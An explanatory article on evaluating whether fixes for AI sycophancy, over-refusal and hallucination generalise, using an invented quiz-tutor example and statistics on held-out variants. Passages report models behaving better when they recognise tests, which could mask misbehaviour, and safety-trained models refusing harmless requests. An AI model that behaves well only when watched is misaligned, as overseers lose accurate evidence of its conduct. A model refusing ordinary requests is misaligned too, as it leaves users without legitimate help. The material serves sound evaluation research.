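The earlier figures for Claude's sycophancy (9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality) come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic worked on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

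Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But pushback can explain very little of the gap between topics. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine points, having it in another 6% of conversations would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations, something else about them must matter more. An obvious candidate, which Anthropic also mentions, is the one-sided accounts people give of their partners.

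To train the next models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the user behavior that had led Claude to give in, such as criticizing its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution.

Anthropic then retested with real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received the first part of each conversation as if it had written the replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and also less often across personal guidance as a whole.

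The training covered one topic and the improvement reached others, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the training carried over. Many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed. Picking conversations in which older models had failed may also favor a newer model, even one no better on average. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the relationship data would have settled most of these questions.

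### How a fix can depend on signs of a test

Prompts written for training and testing often look alike because they are tidy, complete and direct. If the tutor's 2,000 examples all use neat questions with four lettered options, neatness can become a surface cue, just as the grammar of a command did for refusals. The tutor then sticks to its answers in the test but abandons them when a student types "ok so number 7 is def B right". This can happen even if the model has no notion of a test.

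A capable model may also recognize that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If training rewards good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests, it could in principle teach the model to behave well when it recognizes one. In its study of training on documents about well-behaved AIs, OpenAI wrote that such training might make models more aware of evaluations rather than better behaved, but it did not measure this.

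The best evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior comes from experiments that interfere with this recognition. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehavior increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, got a similar result when they removed signs of this recognition from a model's reasoning. Suppressing internal activity can have side effects, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. But the increase means that at least some of the good behavior in those tests depended on the model recognizing them.

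Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail test. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on those scenarios because the model so often wrote that it was probably in a test. The training may have helped both models recognize the test, but later Claude models recognize tests too, and Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios.

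### Does training on sycophancy affect test recognition?

Baek and colleagues looked for a link between sycophancy and recognizing tests. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs to attach to programming questions. In each pair, one paragraph was in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, and the other was in the style of an ordinary user. They also trained each model on documents that associated evaluations with type hints, which are optional labels in Python code. If a model added type hints after the researcher's paragraph and left them out after the ordinary one, it had recognized the researcher's style as a sign of a test.

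They then trained four models to be *more* sycophantic. All four became better at telling the two styles apart, and the improvement was statistically significant in three. One possible reason is that training a model to satisfy people makes it more sensitive to who is asking and what they want. Another is that the model follows the rule about type hints more faithfully, without getting better at detecting tests.

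The experiment doesn't show whether training against sycophancy makes a model better or worse at recognizing tests, because the researchers didn't train any model to be less sycophantic. Baek and colleagues also suggest that some apparent scheming by models is really an attempt to give safety researchers interesting results, but they say their results don't rule out the usual explanation.

They also found that the models judged between 15% and 55% of the prompts to be evaluations, even when a system prompt told them that they were helping real users. Writing the prompts in the researcher's style raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. So a system prompt like this isn't enough to make a test look real, and a developer who writes test prompts in careful technical English adds a cue that they are tests.

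### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers often measure how well a model recognizes tests by counting how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in one, but this can miss many cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports an improvement over Opus 4.5 on this measure. But other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

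Later cards describe the same difficulty. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 recognizes tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, and that it doesn't always put either into words. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

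The card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is the most relevant to fixes. Anthropic reports that the model improved markedly on sycophancy and hallucination over Sonnet 4.6, and that it was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Together, these results raise the question of how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test. They don't show that recognizing tests caused the improvement, since a more capable model could plausibly get better at both avoiding these problems and recognizing tests.

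A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that the task itself can look suspicious. If users bring the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious in real use, so the test still represents its behavior there fairly. Cues that appear only in the test are a problem because the model may behave differently without them.

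### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to remove those cues is to use prompts that real users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation just after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and grades that reply. If OpenAI releases the model, it grades live conversations the same way to check how well the earlier results predicted the model's behavior.

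Researchers used three measures on GPT-5.2 to check whether the replays look real. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test, and monitors searched the original reasoning for remarks about being tested or about oversight in general.

| Source of the prompts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
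| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The replays were nearly indistinguishable from real use on the first measure and fairly close on the other two. The judge mostly relied on obvious features of the tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

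OpenAI could compare the replays with its usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the frequency of a fault changed by at least half between models. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as before. They also underestimated the frequency of one fault by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay system differed from the live one. The forecasts covered faults such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving users about tools, so they are weaker evidence about sycophancy.

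Replays can't find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Each replay also covers only one reply, and a different model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. A developer without real traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

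The tutor's developers could collect sessions from students who agree to it, select those where a student challenged a correct answer without giving a reason, and cut each one just after the challenge. They could then replay these sessions by having both the old and the repaired tutor write the next reply. If the repair reduces how often the tutor abandons a correct answer from 50% to 5% on the written tests, but only from 50% to 35% on the replays, much of its effect depends on something in the written tests. To find out whether that is the tests' tidy style, the developers can rewrite the students' messages in the same style, change nothing else, and run the replays again.

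If a model behaves well only when it classifies a conversation as a test, this may cause fewer problems in a quiz tutor than in most products. When GPT-5.2 misclassified real conversations as tests, the users were often asking for help with school assignments. If the model also classifies students' quiz questions as a test, it could still behave well when answering them. The good behavior would be more likely to disappear when a student stops asking quiz questions and asks for an opinion on an essay.

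## Checking for overcorrection and substitute failures

The tests so far count how often a model still shows the old fault. That count can fall because the model now behaves well or because it has picked up a different fault. For example, a tutor that refuses to discuss quiz answers would pass a test of whether it gives in to students, but the refusal is itself a fault.

### Disagreeing without correcting

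*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar case. In inoculation prompting, the developer fine-tunes a model on examples of a fault paired with an instruction to show that fault, then removes the instruction, hoping the fault will go with it.

An earlier paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reported good results with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on greatest-common-divisor examples that teach a model to agree with the user. Most instructions telling the model that the user was right made it less likely to confirm wrong answers later, both on this task and on others. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left agreement unchanged or increased it.

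The 2026 study rebuilt the arithmetic test to keep the model from learning a shortcut. It tried 16 instructions in each of two positions, with four training runs for each. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced sycophantic agreement the most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 55.3. But in every condition, less than 0.6% of replies were useful, meaning that they rejected the user's false answer and gave the right one.

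The model refused the task, gave no usable answer, avoided committing itself, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's false answer or reasoning. Such replies appeared whenever agreement with the user fell by 10 points or more. A developer who measured only agreement would have reported a large improvement, although almost no user got the right answer. Weak arithmetic may explain some of the missing corrections, since a correction required a calculation, but the replies were unhelpful either way.

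The study concludes that sycophancy is too broad a target for this method and that developers should address the behaviors that make it up separately. For testing, the grader needs more than two labels. The tutor's developers could mark each reply as keeping the right answer, giving in, refusing, giving no clear answer, or disagreeing in tone while accepting the student's reasoning. Only replies that keep the right answer should count as successes.

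Inoculation prompting can also weaken behavior the developer wants. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* explains that a model may treat a fixed training instruction as a surface cue and tie everything it learns to it, so that good traits fade along with the fault when the instruction is removed. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next reduced this effect.

*Inoculate or reflect*, a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced the opposite failure, a model that argues with everyone. Fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant praised users' *correct* answers had made the model agree with 52% of wrong ones. Inoculation cut this to 5.2%. Another repair interrupted a conversation, asked the model what mattered in that situation, and trained it only on its answer. This cut agreement with wrong users to 1.8%, but that figure doesn't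 measure whether the model also argues with users who are right.

But the model repaired by reflection disputed 54.3% of *correct* answers, compared with 14.7% for the inoculated model and 13.2% for the untrained one. If half of all users are right, the reflection model gives a wrong verdict in about 28% of conversations and the inoculated model in about 10%.

When the system prompt said "Always agree with the user", the inoculated model went back to agreeing with 97% of wrong answers, compared with 37% for the other model. Both rates exclude replies that gave no verdict, so they would not count evasions like those the larger study found. The experiment covered one model, one arithmetic task and one training run per method, so the difference in how the two repairs failed matters more than the exact rates.

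### When resisting users means ignoring evidence

A stubborn model is harder to spot than an evasive one, because its replies look fine whenever the user is wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compares how four commercial models and two open ones respond to claims from users and from more credible sources, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. After answering a multiple-choice question, each model received the question again with a claim about the answer. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the claim was right.

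Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's unsupported suggestion 21% of the time and the suggestion of a credible source, such as a textbook, 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 gave the credible source hardly more weight than the user, yet it would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone.

That isn't clearly worse than what Sonnet 5 did. In the other half of the questions, the model started with the right answer, so following the textbook made its answer wrong. The researchers judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had, which is fair because the model doesn't have the answer key. But when a model has strong grounds for its answer, keeping that answer despite a one-line report of what a textbook contains might be reasonable.

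The researchers point out that the two models could also differ because one holds its first answer more firmly. They therefore changed one model at a time, using system prompts that warned only against deferring to the *user* and, in the open models, activation steering. The models deferred to users less, but they also adopted credible sources' suggestions less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

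Pruning, which set 1,000 weights to zero, had the same side effect. The table gives the average shift in log-odds toward the answer a claim supported. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

| Claim | Llama, before pruning | Llama, after | Qwen, before pruning | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

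In the Llama model, pruning reduced the influence of a user's wrong answer by 35% and that of a reliable source's right answer by 53%, so it weakened good corrections more than bad ones. In the Qwen model, the reductions were 42% and 25%. Both models could still learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt, so pruning hadn't stopped them from using information in the prompt altogether.

The researchers conclude that sycophancy about facts is a failure of the useful general process by which a model revises its answers in light of new information. The model gives the user's assertion too much weight. Several other results fit this explanation. Models followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better record, and they usually sided with a professor over the user when the two disagreed. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which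 would be surprising if the model were mainly seeking the user's approval.

Another search for weights used only examples of models following reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors share some weights but far from all of them.

Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger, so the user seems to matter. Approval could also have shaped the habit during training, even if models no longer respond to who is watching.

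The trade-off may come from crude fixes. The system prompts didn't mention evidence, and the examples used to protect the model during pruning included no case of a model rightly changing its answer. Training that includes such cases might do better. *Pressure, What Pressure?* is one attempt, and it scored resistance to pressure separately from attention to evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad call for training that separates the two. So a developer should expect some stubbornness from a simple fix and test for it, but shouldn't assume that every fix must cause it.

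Some damage has no obvious connection to agreement. Steering barely reduced how often the Llama model gave in on the original wordings, but it cut the model's accuracy on general trivia questions from 62.4% to 21.6%. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test, rose slightly, so a single test of general ability can miss this kind of damage.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training has a similar side effect. It can make a model refuse harmless requests, since refusing everything is an easy way to stop harmful replies. Xue and colleagues measured how severe this can be in a Llama model that another developer had altered to stop refusing. They trained it on refusals and harmless examples, using either a large general set of harmless examples or a small set matched to the harmful requests.

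| Test requests | Before safety training | With general harmless examples | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Database questions, refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench, answered | 80% | 0% | 3% |

With the general examples, the model refused nearly everything, as the row above the bottom one shows. The bottom row alone would make this look like a perfect fix. Matched examples helped a great deal and made the model only slightly less safe, but it still refused more than half of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests. With matched examples, this model refused more often than it originally did on all five harmless tests, although the paper's text claims that refusals fell below their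 original level.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a useless reply without one. Kim and Kim used a language model as the judge and told it to separate real help from partial refusals and overcautious answers. Its labels agreed well with human labels, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

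In one study, the reasons in the training replies worked better when they named the action. For a request about counterfeiting money, "counterfeiting money is illegal" was more useful than "this kind of behavior is illegal". With specific reasons, a Llama model answered 80% of one set of harmless questions that sounded alarming, compared with 66% for general reasons. A Mistral model answered 83%, compared with 69%. Harmful replies also became slightly more common with specific reasons, at 4–5% instead of 2–3% for the Llama model and 6–8% instead of 3–4% for the Mistral model.

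The position of the refusal also mattered. Moving the stock sentence from the beginning to the end of the training replies raised the Llama model's answer rate on the same questions from 39% to 60%.

The near-zero refusal rates on medical questions in *HealMed* suggest that leading commercial models refuse harmless requests much less often than these small models. But ordinary medical questions are an easy test. A developer who has just strengthened refusals should test the model on harmless requests that closely resemble the new training examples, because those are the ones it is most likely to refuse wrongly.

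### Guessing, abstaining and accuracy

Measuring hallucination takes more than one number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe *AA-Omniscience*, a test that their company, Artificial Analysis, uses to compare AI models. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It measures both accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and hallucination rate, how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

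The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, the share of *all* questions that the model gets wrong is

$$(1-A)\,H$$

The test also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which is close to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong and abstained columns and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because they are calculated from the published figures.

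| Model and month | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

In September, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had almost the same net score, but Astra gave more correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. Astra would therefore look better to someone comparing only accuracy, and worse to someone comparing only hallucination rates. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

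Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The net score sets $c$ at 1, so a guess raises the expected score when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. With that penalty, Argon would have scored about 27 in September and Astra about 6. A developer should choose $c$ before seeing the results, since a different value can reverse the ranking.

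Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between September and October, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the test changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous ones. Its overall index of model ability now weights accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it doesn't guess more. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is 50%. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions on which it used to abstain, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 57% because only 35 questions remain that it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*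 (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The rate for GPT-6 Astra in October was 50%, and this effect may explain part of the increase.

### Testing in pairs

These side effects are easier to catch if every prompt is paired with one that calls for the opposite response. In the examples below, the model should disagree, refuse or abstain on one prompt and agree, help or answer on the other.

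| Fault | The model should hold back | The model should go along |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with an opinion | The answer is C and the student proposes B | The answer is C and the student proposes C |
| Sycophancy, with pushback | The tutor has correctly answered C and the student asks "are you sure?" | The tutor has wrongly answered B and the student quotes a textbook page that supports C |
| Refusal | A user asks how to get into a colleague's locked filing cabinet and take documents | A user asks how to get documents from their own filing cabinet |
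| Hallucination | A user asks for the date of a concert, and the program they paste doesn't give it | The same program with the date included |

Testing the tutor requires both kinds of sycophancy pair. A tutor that has learned never to choose the student's letter will fail when the student proposes C, but one that has merely become stubborn may pass that test because it would answer C anyway. The stubborn tutor may fail only when it has to change its answer.

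*SycoBench-600* (2026) applies this idea to 600 multiple-choice items in eight subject areas. It measures correction selectivity, which is how well a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Among the seven widely used assistants tested, those that changed their answers more readily were not necessarily more selective.

The invented figures below show why this matters for the tutor. Each version answers 200 questions twice, once when the student proposes a wrong letter and once when the student proposes the right one.

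| Tutor | Accepts the wrong letter | Accepts the right letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| After a rigid fix | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| After a selective fix | 5% | 93% | 88 points |

Both fixes cut the original failure by 55 points, but the rigid one left the tutor slightly worse than before at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The difference in the last column is also the minimum share of questions on which the tutor handled both suggestions correctly. The developers should report the actual share too, because a model that always disagrees gets half of all the prompts right but never handles both suggestions for a question correctly.

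The two halves of each pair should match in length, tone and subject, or the model may tell them apart by a surface cue. If every wrong student writes one line and every right student writes a paragraph, a tutor could pass by trusting long messages. The developers also need to confirm that the model could answer the answerable questions before the repair, and that the textbook passage supports the answer. For pushback, they can edit the transcript so that the tutor seems to have given a wrong answer, which lets them use the same question for both halves of a pair. They should also include some questions that the tutor gets wrong on its own, because correcting a planted mistake is easier when the model already knows the answer.

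## Deciding from the results whether the fix is real

Suppose the quiz tutor's developers have trained a new candidate fix and run all their tests on it. The numbers here are invented. Each row of the table shows how often the tutor dropped a correct answer on a set of 400 prompts, before and after the fix.

| Test prompts | Before | After | Fall in points | Share of failures removed | Transfer ratio |
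|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested phrasing | 50% | 10% | 40 | 80% | |
| Close paraphrases | 48% | 20% | 28 | 58% | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 45% | 33% | 12 | 27% | 0.30 |
| Pushback ("are you sure?") | 40% | 34% | 6 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Turn ten of a conversation | 60% | 55% | 5 | 8% | 0.125 |

The developers also checked how often the tutor accepts a valid correction, such as a textbook passage that contradicts its wrong answer. That rate fell from 90% to 70%.

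### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the fall in failures on a held-out variant divided by the fall on the tested phrasing. For Spanish, it is 12/40, or 0.30. A ratio of 1 means failures fell by the same number of points on both, and a negative ratio means failures rose on the variant. Here the ratio shrinks as the prompts get further from those used to build the fix, in the order the developers had guessed. For comparison, the commands-only safety training in *Mood Matters* had a ratio of 0.13 on the worst grammatical form.

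The ratio is misleading when a variant had few failures before the fix, and the share of failures removed is a better guide. Suppose the tutor dropped 8% of its correct answers with one group of students before the fix and 1% after it. The ratio is 7/40, or about 0.18, which looks as bad as the result for pushback. But the fix removed 88% of the failures in that group, and even a perfect fix would have scored only 0.20.

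The ratio is also unreliable when the fix barely worked on the tested phrasing. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, activation steering had a ratio of about 7 in a Llama model when the user hoped for a particular answer, but only because it had barely reduced failures on the tested phrasings.

### How much the replies can tell

The 400 prompts in each row come from 40 templates, each used with 10 different questions. If one template happens to be very persuasive, the tutor will fail on many of its 10 prompts, so these prompts tell the developers less than 10 unrelated ones would. The within-template correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the results are. It is 0 if prompts with the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is

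$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$$

Dividing 400 by 2.8 gives about 143, so the 400 replies carry as much information as 143 independent ones. If the developers treat the runs before and after the fix as independent, the 95% margin on the 6-point fall under pushback is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{143} + \frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{143}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 5. Ignoring the templates would have given a margin of 7 points. The transfer ratio is just as uncertain, so the difference between 0.15 and 0.125 means nothing.

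The standard reference on this for language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, of Anthropic, recalculated the margins of error for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. Allowing for related questions tripled the margin on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which translates the same 250 math problems into ten languages. So the tutor's developers can't count a question and its Spanish translation as two independent tests.

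The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the real value can be very different. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 among repeated answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark that generates about 45 questions from each maintenance rule, the correlation was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40. At a correlation of 0.9, the tutor's 400 replies would be equivalent to only 44, and the margin on the pushback result would be 20 points. The developers should estimate the correlation from their own results.

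Anyone reporting results also needs to say what they are counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so a reader can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

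### Comparing each prompt with itself

The 11-point margin is wider than it needs to be, because the developers used the same prompts before and after the fix. Some prompts are hard for both versions of the tutor. Comparing each prompt with itself removes much of this shared difficulty from the result. As Miller explains, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{before}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{after}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\text{before}, \text{after})$$

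and the last term is large when both versions fail on the same prompts.

In the pushback test, failures fell from 160 to 136 of the 400 prompts, a drop of 6 points. How confident the developers can be in that drop depends on how many failures the fix corrected and how many it caused, so it helps to report both counts. If the fix corrected 34 failures and caused 10 new ones, the margin of error is about 5 points, and the developers can be fairly confident that the fix helped a little. But if it corrected 94 and caused 70, the margin is still between 10 and 11 points.

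These margins assume that the design effect is still 2.8, but with paired results the design effect depends on how alike the *changes* are within a template. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on a broad academic test, grouping the questions by subject. The median design effect was 1.9, but for one pair it was 31.5 because the gap between those models came mostly from particular subjects. A fix that works on some templates and fails on others could also produce a large design effect. A simple way to handle this is to calculate the fall for each of the 40 templates and use those 40 numbers as the data.

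Testing the unchanged tutor twice is another useful check, because any difference between the two runs must be noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with 40 model configurations, using 30 questions about self-interest with six paraphrases each. Two runs of the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the automatic grader, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better grader.

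Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. For the tutor's pushback test, without pairing, that is about 16 points. The developers could have worked this out beforehand and seen that the test was too small to detect a modest improvement reliably.

They can still decide about pushback. They promised to halve the failures in every group, which here means a fall of 20 points. Even allowing for the wide margin of error, the fall is at most about 17 points, so the fix missed its target. More data would only show whether it helped slightly or not at all.

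### When there are no failures at all

A perfect score has a margin too. If the tutor passes 143 independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/143} \approx 2\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation. If students push back a million times a year, a 2% failure rate would mean 20,000 dropped answers.

Using 143 in this formula gives only a rough answer for 400 related replies. Kaur recommends reporting the exact limit for the actual count (0.75% for 400) and a second limit from a statistical model that allows for the clustering. The developers would have to take the correlation from an earlier run, because a run without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster.

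These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result is evidence about real use only if there is some reason to think the test prompts resemble what users write.

### Average or worst variant

Averaged over the five rows, failures fell from 49% to 30%, but this average depends on how many prompts of each kind the developers included. If 80% of the prompts had used the tested phrasing and the other four rows had supplied 5% each, the same tutor's failure rate would have fallen from 50% to 15%.

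A weighted average makes sense if its weights match real use. If students nearly always write "I think the answer is B" and rarely push back further, the average is a good estimate of how many failures the fix will prevent. But it doesn't show how little the fix does for students in long conversations, which is why the developers promised a result for every group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied the same idea to training by minimizing a model's error on its worst group instead of its average error. This raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points in three applications and kept average accuracy high, but only with added constraints to prevent overfitting. Without them, the models did well on the worst group in the training data but poorly on the same group in new data.

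Judging a fix by its worst group can understate the fix, because some group will always look worst by chance. Even if the fix truly cut failures by 13 points in all four held-out groups, the smallest measured cut would average only about 7 points. This effect grows with the number of groups, so a bad result in one small group is a reason to retest that group before rejecting the fix.

Averages can also hide failures on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and math questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. They therefore also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. If the tutor fails on 10% of questions in each of five wordings, it could be failing on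 the same 10% every time or on as many as 50% of questions once each, and the two cases need different repairs.

### Three verdicts

A fix counts as **a fix across the tested range** if every held-out group meets the target by more than its margin and the behaviors that should stay the same stay within a limit set in advance. The invented fix doesn't qualify. Only the close paraphrases met the target, and their fall of 28 points exceeded the required 24 by less than the margin of about 10.

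A result of "no significant change" isn't enough to show that a behavior stayed the same when it should have. If acceptance of good corrections had gone from 90% to 88%, the margin of error would have been about 7 points, so the true fall could have been as large as 9 points. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the results can't rule out. Readers can then judge whether a change of that size would be acceptable.

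The verdict should also state which situations it covers. For example, the training in *Pressure, What Pressure?* can support a claim about sycophancy toward users who suggest answers or cite authority, but not about sycophancy in general.

The range also includes the model's settings. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice that was 75% harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were not detectably different from those of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often. If the company might turn off the tutor's reasoning to save money, it also has to test the fix with reasoning off.

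**A local patch worth releasing with its limits stated.** This is the right verdict when a fix clearly works on a common or harmful kind of prompt, does little elsewhere, and causes no serious damage. Anthropic's case for training directly on narrow problems applies here, and so does OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. The tutor's fix might have qualified if it had left good corrections alone. The company could then have told teachers:

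> In short English conversations, the tutor now keeps its correct answer much more often when a student suggests a wrong one. It still often gives in when a student asks "are you sure?", when the conversation is in Spanish, or when the conversation is longer. We are working on these problems.

The developers should keep reporting the groups that didn't improve and leave the problem open, because the old test no longer detects it.

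The developers should reject a fix if it works only on wording that few people use, or if it does more harm than good. They should reject the tutor's fix for the second reason. It lowered the tutor's acceptance of good corrections by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the damage is real.

The fix's net effect depends on how often students are right. Suppose that wrongly dropping an answer and wrongly keeping one are equally bad, and that the 20-point loss applies to every kind of challenge. On the tested phrasing, the fix prevents 40 mistakes per 100 bad challenges and causes 20 per 100 good ones, so it helps if more than a third of challenges are bad. For pushback, it prevents only 6 per 100, so at least 77% of challenges must be bad for it to help. At turn ten, at least 80% must be bad. A tutor that is often wrong, as the invented Swahili version was, would do worse with the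 fix than without it.

The company should therefore reject the fix as it stands. The result on the tested phrasing is good enough to justify another attempt that includes examples in which the tutor accepts a good correction. If a test is too small to show whether a fix works, the developers need to test more prompts before they can decide.

### Why used variants can't test the next fix

The developers now know that the tutor gives in to "are you sure?", so they will naturally train it on that kind of pushback. Once they do, their pushback prompts are no longer a held-out test.

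This is true even if the prompts never enter the training data. Suppose the developers try ten repairs, none of which has any effect on pushback, and keep the one with the best score. If the results vary independently, that repair will appear to cut pushback failures by about 6 points through luck alone, the same fall as in the table. (The effect is smaller if all ten tutors tend to fail on the same prompts.)

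Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a held-out set gives a valid estimate because the model doesn't depend on it. Once developers use the results to choose their next step, the next model depends on that set, and the usual margins of error no longer apply.

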